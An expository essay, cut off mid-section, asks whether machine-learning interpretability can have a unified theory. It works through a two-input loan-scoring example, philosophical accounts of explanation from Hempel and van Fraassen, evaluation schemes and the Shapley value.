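# Can there be a unified theory of machine-learning interpretability?

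## What a unified framework would have to deliver

Interpretability, in machine learning, is the degree to which a given person can understand a model well enough for a stated purpose. Researchers in this area, often called explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), develop methods for producing explanations. An explanation is an answer to a question about a model or one of its outputs. It can be a sentence, a chart, a list of numbers or a second, simpler model. Many such methods exist, but there is no agreed theory of what makes an explanation good. A unified framework would supply a single theory from which the definition, quality and limits of explanations follow, for all methods and uses.

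Researchers disagree about whether a universal definition of interpretability is possible. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) calls current research ill-posed because the community has no agreed definition of interpretability, and it offers one. It also cites Murphy's contrary claim from 2023 that a universal mathematical definition will never exist.

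### Models and explanations

A trained model is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to examples. In supervised learning, the most common kind of training, the developer starts from records that contain both the inputs and the right answer. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of patients in critical care. The inputs, or features, are characteristics such as age and existing conditions, and the answer, or target, is whether the patient died. The developer chooses a general form of function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and the training procedure sets them so that the function's outputs come close to the recorded answers. The developer hopes the function will also predict well for new patients.

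The resulting rule is stored only in the model's parameters, and a large neural network has billions of them. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes two reasons why a model may be a black box: the observer may lack access to its internals, or may find them too complex to follow. Disclosing the internals solves only the first problem. A person can take in a whole model at once only when it has few features and simple relations between them. Barbiero and colleagues point out that a person could not check their understanding of an image classifier by trying every input, since even an image of ten by ten black-or-white pixels can take 2^100 forms, about 10^30.

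Most explanations belong to one of four kinds. A developer can restrict the model to a form that people can follow, such as a short decision tree or a linear formula. Feature attribution leaves the model unchanged and scores each input feature's contribution to the output, either across the whole model or for one prediction; the widely used tools LIME and SHAP work this way. A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have produced a different output. If the person affected could make that change, the explanation also offers recourse, a way to get a different decision. The fourth kind, analysis of internal components, is the usual approach to large neural networks. Researchers train small classifiers, known as probes, to find out what information the network's activations carry, or they switch off parts of the network to see which ones a behaviour depends on.

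### Faithfulness and intelligibility

Pinto and Paquette, who work on software that predicts how pupils learn, argue in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) that a useful explanation needs a minimum of both faithfulness and intelligibility, which they consider independent. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model computes. Intelligibility is how well the intended reader can understand and use it.

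A medical example from Haufe and colleagues shows that an explanation can be easy to understand without being faithful to the model. Suppose that a disease is associated with high blood pressure but not with age, and that normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model will compare each patient's reading with what is normal at that age, so for a given reading, greater age *lowers* the predicted risk. If the model flags a man of eighty and the accompanying software reports that his age raised his risk, any doctor could understand that explanation, but it would be false of the model. If the model is a neural network, a printout of all its parameters would be perfectly faithful, but the doctor would learn nothing from it.

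Age in this example is a suppressor variable, an input that has no statistical link to the target but helps the model remove irrelevant variation from another input. Suppressors are a problem for one part of Pinto and Paquette's scheme. Pinto and Paquette treat plausibility, meaning agreement with human intuition, as a precondition of intelligibility, and they take a faithful but implausible explanation as evidence of a fault in the model. Here the true explanation is that the man's age counted in his favour, which many doctors would find implausible even though the model is working correctly. Haufe and colleagues warn that experts may reject correct explanations when a model relies on patterns they do not know about.

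Researchers agree less on how faithful an explanation must be. Some accept an approximate account if it gives a particular user enough understanding for a particular task, while Pinto and Paquette ask for high but not perfect faithfulness.

### A loan model and four people who ask about it

Trouble over what to explain does not begin with complexity. Take a bank that scores loan applicants with the function

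f(x1, x2) = x1

where x1 is the applicant's income and x2 is the wealth of the applicant's neighbourhood, each measured in standard deviations from its average. The bank feeds in both numbers, but the score is simply the income, and neighbourhood wealth plays no part in it. The two inputs correlate at 0.8, because people with high incomes tend to live in rich neighbourhoods.

The function comes from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019), where its two yes-or-no inputs always agreed. The paper showed that one version of an attribution method gives x2 a share of zero, while another version of the same method does not. The first correctly reflects that changing x2 while holding x1 fixed does not change the score, and the second that x2 alone predicts the score rather well. If the relation between the inputs is linear, applicants from a neighbourhood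 one standard deviation below average score 0.8 below average, and x2 accounts for 64 per cent of the variation in scores.

Four people want to know about this model.

| Who asks | The question | The answer for this model |
|---|---|---|
| A refused applicant | What could I change so that the bank would lend to me? | Income. Moving to a richer neighbourhood would make no difference. |
| The loan officer | Is this refusal sound, given how similar applicants turned out? | Look at past applicants with a similar income and at whether they repaid. |
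| The developer | Which inputs does the function use, and which can I remove? | It uses x1. The developer can remove x2. |
| A regulator | Do people from poor neighbourhoods get lower scores, and by what route? | They do, because their incomes are lower on average. The function makes no direct use of the neighbourhood. |

Credit has been the standard example of this kind of difference for some years. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya et al., 2019) describes a loan officer who wants to check an applicant's approval by looking at similar people the bank also approved, and another applicant who wants an explanation drawn from his own profile. *AI Explainability 360* (2021), which describes the software toolkit that grew out of that work, adds a data scientist who needs an overview of the whole model, and matches each of the three people with a different method.

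Chen and colleagues, in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), call attributions true to the model if they credit only the inputs the model uses, and true to the data if they also credit inputs correlated with those. They think the first kind is right for most applications, because the aim there is to explain the model itself. That kind suits the developer, but a regulator given only the developer's answer, that x2 has no effect, would miss that scores closely follow neighbourhood wealth. The choice between the two is still controversial, according to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026).

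A higher income would raise the applicant's score, but we can't tell from the model's function alone whether it would also make the applicant more likely to repay. Haufe and colleagues object to recourse advice that treats these two effects as the same, because a change can alter a model's output without altering the outcome it predicts.

### Four meanings of "unified"

Proposals for a unified framework differ in what they try to unify, and some aim only at a shared vocabulary. In *XAI Handbook*, Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues (2021) collected definitions of "explanation" and "interpretation" from twelve works. These works variously define an explanation as information about causes, an approximate copy of the model, a set of features, or the degree to which an observer understands. Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues propose that an explanation is the process of describing facts about a model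 to help a person understand them, and that an interpretation assigns a meaning to the description. They argue that common terms would let researchers compare methods. *GFGE* (2026) still finds the concepts fragmented and provides a common notation for the steps by which different methods generate explanations. Its comparison checks whether the notation can describe the methods but does not assess the quality of the explanations.

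A second ambition is to write many methods as one formula with different settings. This shows which assumption separates two methods that looked unrelated. But a common formula need not settle a disagreement. The two attributions that conflict over x2 are both Shapley values, which divide up a total using a rule from game theory, and the formula doesn't determine which version the bank should use.

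Pinto and Paquette want a common measure of quality, with faithfulness and intelligibility at the top and more specific criteria beneath them. They say the criteria must depend on the intended users, so anyone applying the measure must first identify those users.

In the most demanding sense, a unified theory would take the user and the purpose as inputs. Given "a refused applicant who wants a different decision", it would return the kind of explanation to look for, a way of scoring candidate explanations, and the conditions under which no good explanation exists. The definition that Barbiero and colleagues propose goes some way towards this by making interpretability relative to a user. Under their definition, a function is interpretable to someone who, reasoning in their own terms, arrives at the same results. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) has a similar scope. It follows the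 model of unified theories in physics and tries to derive interpretable methods from a small set of symmetries. A shared vocabulary, formula or measure would be a useful part of such a theory, but a proposal can provide any one of these without coming close to the full theory.

### Six requirements

A theory in this most demanding sense should do six things:

1. State exactly what an explanation explains.
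2. Rank explanations for a stated purpose.
3. Predict where a method will fail.
4. Allow tests that could count against it.
5. Cover both small models of tabular data and large language models.
6. Say what to do when several stakeholders, meaning people who build, use or check a model or whom it affects, need answers at once.

Each of these requirements answers a complaint about existing work. Many of the complaints come from position papers, so the requirements are more like standards that researchers have urged on their field than findings, though experiments and proofs support several of them.

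The demand for a stated object comes from Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, who observed in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) that nobody had formally stated a concrete problem for XAI methods to solve. Haufe and colleagues criticize LIME on the same grounds, arguing that its developers did not define which features it should highlight, so whatever it highlights counts as important.

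The question "Does the model depend on x2?" has at least two meanings, which can have opposite answers for the same model. Suppose the target Y and an input X2 are independent, and the other input is X1 = Y − X2. The best linear model adds the two inputs and recovers Y exactly. Its formula gives x2 as much weight as x1, but its output is statistically independent of X2. The loan model's formula leaves x2 out, but its output correlates with x2 at 0.8.

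*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) contains a proposal for removing the ambiguity. It treats an explanation as a simpler stand-in that answers questions about the model, and asks researchers to declare a distribution μ of questions, a set E of admissible explanations, and a measure D of the gap between two answers. The error of an explanation e is then its average gap over the questions:

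L(e) = average, over questions q drawn from μ, of D(the model's true answer to q, the answer that e gives to q)

For the loan model, the developer's μ contains questions about what happens when only one input changes, and the regulator's μ contains questions about average scores in different neighbourhoods. The statement "x2 has no effect" answers every question the developer has about x2, but it is badly wrong as an answer to the regulator.

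Once a researcher has fixed the three ingredients, the best explanation is objectively the one with the smallest error. This ranks explanations for a purpose, but only by their fidelity to the model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explicitly excludes studies of what people understand, and the applicant's case depends on what people understand. Mittelstadt notes that a complete explanation may help with debugging but be useless to someone who wants to know what in their financial history most affected a loan decision. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that an evaluation should match the contribution a researcher claims. They distinguished application-grounded evaluation, with real users on the real task, from human-grounded evaluation, with people on simplified tasks, and functionally grounded evaluation, which uses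 a formal proxy and no people. They also suggested a matrix with real-world tasks as rows, methods as columns and performance in the cells. *Explanation from Specification* (2020) describes the hypothesis behind the matrix, that a few hidden factors, such as the user's expertise, might explain the whole pattern. A theory that identified those factors could predict performance in cells that nobody had tested.

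Chen and colleagues trained a model on real loan data to predict default, then altered applicants' features in the order in which each version of the Shapley value ranked them. The predicted risk of default fell far more with the version that is true to the model. The result is good evidence that this version suits an applicant who wants a better score, but not that the applicant would be more likely to repay, because the experiment measured only the model's prediction. Without a stated purpose, rankings of methods are easy to manipulate. Haufe and colleagues cite findings that the available quality metrics rank the same methods differently, and that a developer can make a method look especially faithful by choosing the metric.

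Failures of explanation methods have mostly been discovered one at a time. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the standard analysis of the period reported brain activity that predicted social emotion. The equivalent in machine learning is an explanation of a network that has learned nothing. The paper demonstrates this using BERT, a language model, with random parameters and 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the network's internal activity correlated with whether a review was favourable, and a probe could partly predict this from the network's activity. A routine statistical correction removes the correlations. The harder cases are effects that look large compared with pure chance but not compared with a random network. Earlier researchers had obtained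 plausible explanations of random networks from feature attribution, circuit discovery (the search for the part of a network that carries out a task) and several other methods.

A unified theory should have predicted these results. The proposed diagnosis is a lack of identifiability, meaning that the available evidence and stated assumptions don't narrow the possibilities to one answer or one class of equivalent answers. Sometimes many explanations fit the same observations, and restricting which explanations are admissible helps. In other cases, several pathways in the network could each produce the behaviour alone, and researchers need further interventions, in which they set part of the network to a chosen value and observe the effect. Wilming and colleagues give a small example of such a prediction. They derived formulas for how popular methods behave on a two-input problem and proved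 that most of them assign non-zero importance to a suppressor whenever the noise in the two inputs is correlated.

Explanations are hard to test because the correct explanation of a real model is usually unknown. The popular substitute is to remove a feature that an explanation calls important and see whether the model's accuracy drops. In the example where the model adds its inputs to recover Y, removing x2 ruins the prediction, so an explanation that highlights x2 passes. Haufe and colleagues consider this a flaw in the test, since x2 carries no information about the target. But x2 is important to a developer deciding which inputs to keep, and for that purpose the test gives the right result. It misleads only when someone uses it to answer a different question. Haufe and colleagues recommend testing on artificial data built so that the right explanation is known, though they concede that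 such data cannot reproduce every feature of real settings. An easier check, from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, is to run the same method on randomised versions of the network. Twenty versions are enough to reach a p-value below 0.05, since the smallest attainable value is 1/21. A framework that can describe every method and rules out no result would pass all such checks, so passing them would be no evidence for it.

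The loan model has two inputs, and each has a name that a person can understand. A large language model takes in a string of text, and its internal activations have no labels, so researchers have to decide what the parts are before they can assign any of them a share of the output. The model can also explain its answers in words, but these explanations often don't match the computation that produced the answers. A unified framework would have to cover both kinds of model, because the same people ask for explanations of both. European law on AI requires that deployers be able to interpret the output of "high-risk AI systems", and a bank that replaced its formula with a language model would still face the same applicant, officer, developer and regulator. There is some reason to hope that one theory could cover both, since identifiability problems arise for attributions on small models and for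 circuits in large ones.

Those four people may also all ask about the same refusal on the same day. A regulator, a physician and a developer raise different questions about a model, and Haufe and colleagues conclude that "No single explanation can be the answer to all three questions". *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which uses credit scoring as its example, also complains that current methods suit developers and produce output that is alien to people without machine-learning experience. The natural response is to give each person a separate explanation, and *GFGE* likewise requires a shared account to preserve the differences between audiences.

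Separate explanations still have to coexist. The bank would tell its developer that neighbourhood wealth contributes nothing and tell the regulator that it predicts most of the variation in scores. An applicant who saw both statements could reasonably suspect a lie, and would sometimes be right. Mittelstadt describes a law school whose admissions model depends on ethnicity, entrance exam results and grades over several years. An explanation could truthfully mention any one of these, and whoever selects it can conceal the others. A theory for several stakeholders would have to define which differences between their explanations are legitimate and who may choose among them. Haufe and colleagues would begin by assessing what each party needs to know and would seek consensus across disciplines on how to formalise it, but this does not settle whose need comes first when the parties disagree.

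## Arguments that a good explanation depends on who asks

Some researchers think that the differences between people like the applicant, the loan officer, the developer and the regulator rule out a general theory of explanation. Their argument has three steps:

1. An explanation is an answer to a question.
2. People ask different questions about the same output, and a good answer to one question can be a bad answer to another.
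3. So the quality of an explanation depends on who asks for it, and no general theory can say what a good explanation is.

The first two steps come from a long dispute in the philosophy of science and are well supported. The second half of step 3 needs a further assumption that has much less support.

### Hempel's model

Under Carl Hempel's deductive-nomological model, which he set out with Paul Oppenheim in 1948, what counts as an explanation does not depend on who asks. ("Nomological" means roughly "lawful".) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes the model as the starting point of the modern debate. The model defines an explanation as a valid deductive argument with true premises, whose conclusion describes the event to be explained. At least one premise must be a law of nature that the argument needs to be valid. An astronomer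 can explain the future position of Mars by deducing it from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and their present positions and velocities. Hempel thought such a derivation gives understanding because it shows that the event was to be expected.

The loan model fits this pattern if we treat the bank's scoring rule as a law. Suppose the bank refuses everyone who scores below the average of zero, and an applicant's income is half a standard deviation below average. His score equals his standardized income, so it is −0.5 and the bank refuses him.

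Too many derivations fit this account. We can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height and the angle of the sun. We can equally deduce the height from the shadow and the angle, but hardly anyone would say that the shadow explains the height. The philosopher Wesley Salmon gave another counterexample. All men who regularly take birth control pills fail to get pregnant, and John Jones is a man who regularly takes them. We can deduce that he will not get pregnant, even though the pills have nothing to do with it.

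Both problems occur with the loan model. Because score and income are equal, one can deduce the applicant's low income from his low score, but the score does not explain why his income is low. The bank refuses everyone who has a below-average income and lives in a poor neighbourhood, so a valid derivation of the applicant's refusal can mention his neighbourhood, even though the model ignores it.

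A common diagnosis is that an explanation must cite causes, and neither the shadow nor the pills caused what they were used to explain. Requiring causes rules out the bad derivations without referring to the asker. But the refusal has many causes, including the applicant's income, his employer's decision to cut his hours, the bank's choice of cut-off and the developer's decision to score people by income at all. Each of these can appear in a true derivation of the refusal, and Hempel's conditions don't determine which derivation answers a particular person's question.

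### Explanations as answers to why-questions

The best-known attempt to fill this gap comes from van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, who made the question part of the theory. He defined a why-question as a set of three things,

Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩

where P is the topic, the fact that the asker wants explained. X is the contrast class, a set of alternatives that includes the topic. R is the relevance relation, which determines what sort of fact can count as a reason. Someone who asks why an electrical conductor is warped may want to know why this conductor warped when another did not, or why it warped when it could have kept its shape. The same person may be asking for the events that led to the warping, or for the function that the bent shape serves in the power station. The words are the same each time, and the context settles which question they express.

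A direct answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A", where P is the topic and X is its contrast class. Anyone who gives this answer claims that P is true, that the other members of X are false, that A is true, and that A bears the relation R to P and X. If a question assumes something false, it should be corrected instead. For example, if the applicant asks why the bank refused him and lent to a colleague with the same income, the bank should reply that this didn't happen, because its model gives applicants with the same income the same decision.

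The scheme makes it possible to say exactly how two people can ask "Why did the bank refuse this man?" and mean different things.

| | The refused applicant | A regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | The bank refused this man. | The bank refused this man. |
| Contrast class | The bank refused him, or it lent to him. | The bank refused him, or it refused someone from a rich neighbourhood. |
| Relevance relation | Facts he could change that would alter his score | Facts about where people live that alter the chance of refusal |
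| Answer | His income is below average. | He lives in a poor neighbourhood, where most people have below-average incomes. |

Van Fraassen then proposed three tests for an answer A: how likely A is to be true, how strongly it favours the topic over the rest of the contrast class, and how it compares with rival answers. The regulator's answer does well on the second test. If both inputs follow a normal distribution, the bank refuses half of all applicants, but 91 per cent of those from neighbourhoods one standard deviation below average in wealth and 9 per cent of those from neighbourhoods one standard deviation above.

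The third test is harder for the regulator's answer to pass. Once we know the man's income, learning his neighbourhood does not change the probability of refusal, so income "screens off" neighbourhood. Van Fraassen's own example is a university that admitted a smaller share of women than of men because women tended to apply to departments with lower admission rates. "Janet applied in history" screens off "Janet is a woman" as a reason for her rejection, and he counts it as the better answer. By the same reasoning, income should be a better answer than neighbourhood. However, he added that screening off matters only if the fact that does the screening also answers the question asked, so a slight change in R can change which answer is best. Income is part of the answer if the regulator wants to know by what route neighbourhood affects refusals, but not if the regulator wants to know only whether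 refusals follow where people live. In that case, the neighbourhood answer stands.

This states exactly what an explanation explains, which is the first of the six requirements. Van Fraassen's account only partly meets the second, a ranking of explanations for a stated purpose. He had no formula for weighing how likely an answer is against how strongly it favours the topic, and he doubted that combining the two into one number was worthwhile. He also said he was less confident in his account of evaluation than in his account of questions.

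Van Fraassen made a more ambitious claim about the flagpole, that the direction of explanation depends on the interests of the people talking. In his short story, a guest asks why a tower has to cast such a long shadow over the terrace. The owner replies that he built it 175 feet high, one foot for every year since Marie Antoinette's birth, and that the height determines the shadow. A housemaid later says he chose the height so that the shadow would reach the terrace, where he had once declared his love to a maid. In her version, the shadow explains the height. But the owner's plan for the shadow came before the tower and caused its height, so the explanation still runs from cause to effect. Similarly, if a bank sets its cut-off to refuse half its applicants, the refusal rate explains the cut-off only because somebody chose the rate first.

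A more damaging objection, from Kitcher and Salmon, is that without restrictions on the relevance relation R, the theory becomes an "anything goes" theory of explanation. If R links the man's refusal to the number of letters in his surname, then "because your surname has seven letters" is a direct answer. Van Fraassen was willing to admit even witches' spells at this stage, since answers are evaluated later. But the evaluation uses only part of what people in the conversation know, and he left the choice of that part to the context as well.

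Kitcher and Salmon presented him with a dilemma, because restricting R would commit him to the view that theories can have an objective virtue beyond fitting what we observe, which he wanted to avoid. Interpretability researchers have less reason to worry about this, because they can experiment on the model they are explaining. The bank can rerun its model with a different surname and see that the score stays the same. If R must be a relation that such experiments can confirm, the surname cannot explain the score, whatever the asker's interests are.

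### The same argument in machine learning

Zachary Lipton reached a similar position in 2018 by examining how his own field, computer science, used the term "interpretability". He argued that it names several distinct ideas. Researchers who claimed it for their methods had different aims, including trust, fair decisions and the discovery of causes, and pursued them by different means. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, builds on Lipton's distinction between transparency, which concerns the inside of a model, such as its parameters, and post-hoc interpretability, which concerns the function the model computes. Lipton's argument is a good reason for researchers to state their aim, but it leaves open whether the aims have enough in common for one theory to cover them.

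In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim started from the need for explanations. They pointed out that some systems, such as those that sort post or prevent aircraft collisions, work well without any. People accept such systems either because mistakes have no serious consequences or because engineers have studied and tested the problem thoroughly. An explanation becomes necessary when the developers could not write down everything they want from the system.

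Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish incompleteness in how a problem is defined from uncertainty. An engineer who is unsure of a missile's position can express the doubt as a variance, but a bank that wants to lend fairly may not have a complete definition of fairness. In another example, a clinical system controls cholesterol without considering whether patients will keep to the treatment. An explanation can help people notice what such a goal leaves out. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore suggest that the right kind of explanation may depend on which part of the problem is incomplete and how badly.

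Their three levels of evaluation, from the previous section, follow from this. At the application-grounded level, loan officers would decide real cases using an explanation, and researchers would compare the results with those of officers who had explanations written by other people. At the human-grounded level, people could choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, or say what would have to change for the output to be different. These tasks measure different abilities, and an explanation that helps with one may not help with another. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend functionally grounded evaluation mainly for types of model that have already done well in experiments with people, because otherwise nobody knows whether a proxy such as the number of features measures anything useful.

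Neither concluded that a general account was impossible, and they wanted to build one from the data of such experiments. Others have been more pessimistic. In *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach call intelligibility a human-centred concept that "lacks a one-size-fits-all solution". Upol Ehsan and Mark Riedl argued in 2022 that a single definition of explainable AI is neither feasible nor desirable at this stage, because different groups are still forming different understandings of the technology and an early standard would cut that process short. Murphy makes the strongest claim, that there will never be a universal mathematical definition.

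These claims differ in strength. Ehsan and Riedl's is about timing, so researchers could follow their advice and still arrive at a unified theory later. Murphy's covers all future work, so it requires some reason why nobody could ever express the dependence on the user mathematically. There is a little evidence that this dependence follows a pattern. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (2020) reports several definitions of explainability from its participants. The wording differed, but every definition referred to the context of use, the people with a stake in the model, the explanation's goal, and the need to compress the model into something digestible. This doesn't prove much, because people who have been discussing a subject together may simply share a vocabulary, but we wouldn't expect such agreement if every user's needs were unlike everyone else's.

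### Explanations that do not depend on the asker

One reply to the whole argument accepts that people differ but denies that this affects what an explanation is. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that philosophers' ordinary accounts of explanation already apply to neural networks, as they would to any other phenomenon. Two of the four accounts they consider are Hempel's deductive model and his inductive-statistical model. In the latter, a fact explains an event by making it probable, as a mutated BRCA1 gene may explain a patient's breast cancer. In the causal-mechanical account, an explanation traces the processes and interactions that led to an event. In the new mechanist account, it identifies the parts and activities that regularly bring the event about.

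Complexity does not make a network less explainable on any of these accounts. An output that follows from the input and one law also follows from the input and a hundred laws that jointly entail that law. The longer derivation is harder to follow, but it is still an explanation. Erasmus and colleagues conclude that if greater accuracy involves a trade-off, it is with understanding rather than explainability.

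They define interpretation as something a person does to one explanation to produce another that is easier to understand. An interpretation can be total or partial, global or local, and either exact in structure or approximate. The user plays a role in their theory only at this step. A unified framework could likewise have one part that defines explanations for everyone and another that adapts them to particular readers.

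One weakness of the division is that Hempel's model, which is part of the fixed core, still allows the derivation that mentions the applicant's neighbourhood. Räz makes the general point that bad explanations also fit Hempel's model, so showing that a piece of reasoning fits it does not show that the reasoning is a good explanation. Erasmus and colleagues would answer that they are defining explanations, good or bad, and they accept that a causal account may be useful for questions of relevance.

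The other weakness is that the applicant and the regulator differ in what they are asking, not in what they can understand. Each could easily follow the other's answer but would find that it answered the wrong question, and simplifying it would not help. The division works for an expert and a layperson who ask the same thing. Erasmus and colleagues could reply that the applicant and the regulator want different facts explained. The applicant wants to know why the bank refused him when it could have lent to him, and the regulator wants to know why it refused him rather than somebody from a richer district. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the choice of what to explain depend on the asker, even if the definition of an explanation does not.

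Räz accepts more of the argument. He thinks there are several kinds of interpretability and several kinds of scientific explanation, though the variety of one doesn't establish the variety of the other, because machine learning and science are different things. He classifies explanations by which part of machine learning they explain and which parts they use to do it. The parts include the data, the function, the model that computes it and the training procedure. This classification shows that a good explanation of an output may have to draw on the model's internals. It is therefore a mistake, though a common one, to infer that the internals are of no use to people affected by a decision who only want the output explained.

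Räz also warns that a theory built on van Fraassen's contrast classes can leave out objections to the model itself. An applicant who asks what he would have to change to get a loan takes the bank's model for granted. His best complaint might be that the bank should have used a different model, but a contrast between his own possible incomes excludes that complaint. Open questions such as "Why did I get this result?" are less focused, but they leave room for it. The explanation that best answers someone's question may therefore serve that person's interests badly.

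He is a pluralist, but he rejects the idea that context decides everything. Suppose the applicant asks which profiles close to his own would have received a loan. People may disagree about what "close" means, but the answer has to come from facts about where the model's outputs switch from refusal to approval. Explanations need to be both factual and understandable, and these requirements conflict. The full history of a model, its training and its data would be entirely factual, but nobody could take it in, and simplifying it would make it less accurate.

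Räz hopes for a limited set of reasonable requests for explanation, each with a limited set of acceptable answers. He calls this a "heterogeneous theory" and says that nobody has yet identified the two sets. Despite the label, such a theory would come close to ranking explanations for a stated purpose. It would not be a unified framework if it only listed the pairs of requests and answers, with no common principle from which to derive them.

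### Does relativity rule out a general theory?

Steps 1 and 2 of the argument show that an explanation's quality depends on who asks. The conclusion is a different claim, that there is no general way to determine an explanation's quality for a given asker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to 20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* point out that a feature of explanations that looks relative to context can sometimes be "de-relativized" by spelling out how it depends on the context. Van Fraassen's triple does this for the contrast class and the relevance relation.

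Statistical decision theory, the study of how best to choose under uncertainty, shows how a theory can do the same for quality. Suppose a bank lost 0, 0, 2, 8 and 20 thousand pounds on its last five loans of a certain kind, and three analysts must each forecast the loss on the next one as a single number. They differ only in their loss function, the rule for measuring how bad each error is.

| How bad an error is | Best forecast (thousand pounds) |
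|---|---|
| The square of its size | 6, the mean |
| Its size | 2, the median |
| Its size, with underestimates counting three times as much | 8 |

No forecast is best for all three analysts, so the quality of a forecast depends on who needs it. But all three answers come from the same rule, which is to choose the number with the smallest average loss. The analysts' disagreement doesn't make a general theory of forecasting impossible, because the theory takes the loss function as an input and predicts how they will disagree.

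Even if a good explanation depends on who asks, a unified theory is not ruled out if it can take the asker as an input. The error formula in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* allows for this, since the distribution of questions can differ between the developer and the regulator, and Barbiero and colleagues define interpretability relative to a user. If Murphy meant that no formula can define interpretability from the model alone, he was very likely right, but a formula could still take both the model and the user as inputs.

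Defenders of this argument would have to show that a unified theory cannot use the asker as an input. This could be true for several reasons.

The input might be so unconstrained that the theory rules nothing out. Kitcher and Salmon made this objection to van Fraassen. It also applies to decision theory, because someone can invent a loss function that makes any forecast the best one, however silly. Analysts avoid this by fixing the loss function before they look at the forecasts, and a theory of explanation likewise needs the question fixed before the explanations are judged. If the bank has to record the applicant's question first, most explanations will fail, whereas any explanation will pass if the bank can decide afterwards what he "really" wanted to know.

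It might also be impossible to state the asker's goal, which the theory needs as input. This is a real difficulty, because Doshi-Velez and Kim think people need explanations precisely when they can't fully specify their goals. An analyst who could not write down a loss function could not minimise it. Still, partial knowledge is often enough to reject bad options. A forecast of 25 thousand pounds is worse than a forecast of 20 thousand for all three analysts, so someone who did not know which of the three loss functions applied could still discard it. Similarly, a false statement about what the bank's model computes would help none of the four people who ask about it, except by accident. A theory that worked with partly specified goals would leave some explanations unranked, much as van Fraassen's tests do.

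A third possibility is that the dependence on the asker follows no pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two senses in which a theory of explanation can be "pragmatic". In the first, the theory ties explanation to goals that people generally share, such as prediction and control, as Hempel's model does. In the second, explanation depends on the psychology of particular people or on local context, often in ways too varied for a general theory to capture. Only the second sense threatens a unified framework. According to the entry, Hempel and Salmon both accepted that audiences differ in what they find illuminating, so this fact alone doesn't settle whether explanation is pragmatic in the second sense.

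Psychologists have found some regularity. The encyclopedia cites work by Lombrozo from 2010, in which people preferred explanations that appeal to relationships that hold across changing circumstances. It also cites Lien and Cheng, who in 2000 presented evidence that people prefer to describe a cause at the level that maximises

Δp = Pr(effect | cause) − Pr(effect | no cause)

If the cause is described as "an income below average", the loan model refuses every applicant with the cause and no one else, so Δp is 1. If it is described as "an income more than one standard deviation below average", the model still refuses everyone with the cause, but it also refuses 41 per cent of the other applicants, so Δp falls to 0.59. A preference for the first description would not depend on whether the person asking is an applicant or a regulator. Such results concern people's judgements about ordinary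 causes, so they show that some preferences are widely shared, but not how much preferences still differ from person to person.

The matrix of tasks and methods that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed could settle whether the argument from relativity succeeds in practice. Suppose it had 100 tasks and 50 methods, or 5,000 cells. If three hidden factors explained performance, 450 numbers would be enough to reproduce the whole table, three for each task and three for each method. If no small set of factors worked, each combination would need its own experiment, and the argument would succeed. The factors that Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest include the user's expertise, how much time the user has, and whether the question is about one decision or the whole model. They expect a doctor preventing an error at the bedside and a moderator judging a social media post to have similar needs, since both must decide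 a single case quickly. Filling the matrix would be expensive, because each cell requires a test in a real application.

### One record for several askers

Even if the asker can be an input, the result is a separate ranking for each person, but the sixth requirement concerns what to do when several people need answers about the same decision. The 2026 paper *Explanation for Whom?* addresses this case. It starts from the premise that a developer and a regulator can study the same feature-attribution plot and disagree about whether it explains anything. Faithfulness, sparsity and stability describe how an explanation relates to the model, but reveal little about how it relates to the question. The paper traces this problem to Hempel's model.

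It proposes a property called hospitality. A record of a decision is hospitable if several legitimate questions about the case each get a marked answer drawn from that same decision, and if the record shows where the answers diverge. This differs from both searching for one best explanation and giving each audience its own.

A single record of the loan refusal could include both the applicant's question, answered "income", and the regulator's question, answered "neighbourhood, through income". It would also explain that the answers differ on neighbourhood because the applicant asked what would change his score, while the regulator asked what correlates with refusal. An applicant who read the regulator's answer in this record would have less reason to suspect a lie than if he had found it in a separate document.

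Hospitality is a general standard that anyone can apply to any record, whoever is asking, so people can agree on it even if they accept that explanations depend on the asker. Its weak point is the word "legitimate", because someone has to decide which questions count as legitimate. If the bank decides, it can exclude the question about neighbourhoods, and the record will then show no divergence.

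## Mathematics that puts many explanation methods in one form

A theory that takes the person asking as an input needs a formula for that input to go into. Feature attribution has the best-developed candidates. Since 2017, researchers have shown that dozens of attribution methods, which their inventors justified in quite different ways, are the same calculation with different settings.

### The Shapley value

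The best-known calculation comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley considered how the members of a team should divide what they earn together, given a function v(S) for what any subset S of them would earn without the rest. His answer was to let the members join one at a time, credit each with the rise in earnings when they join, and average the credit over every possible order of joining. With M members, the share of member i is

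φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every subset S that leaves out i. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

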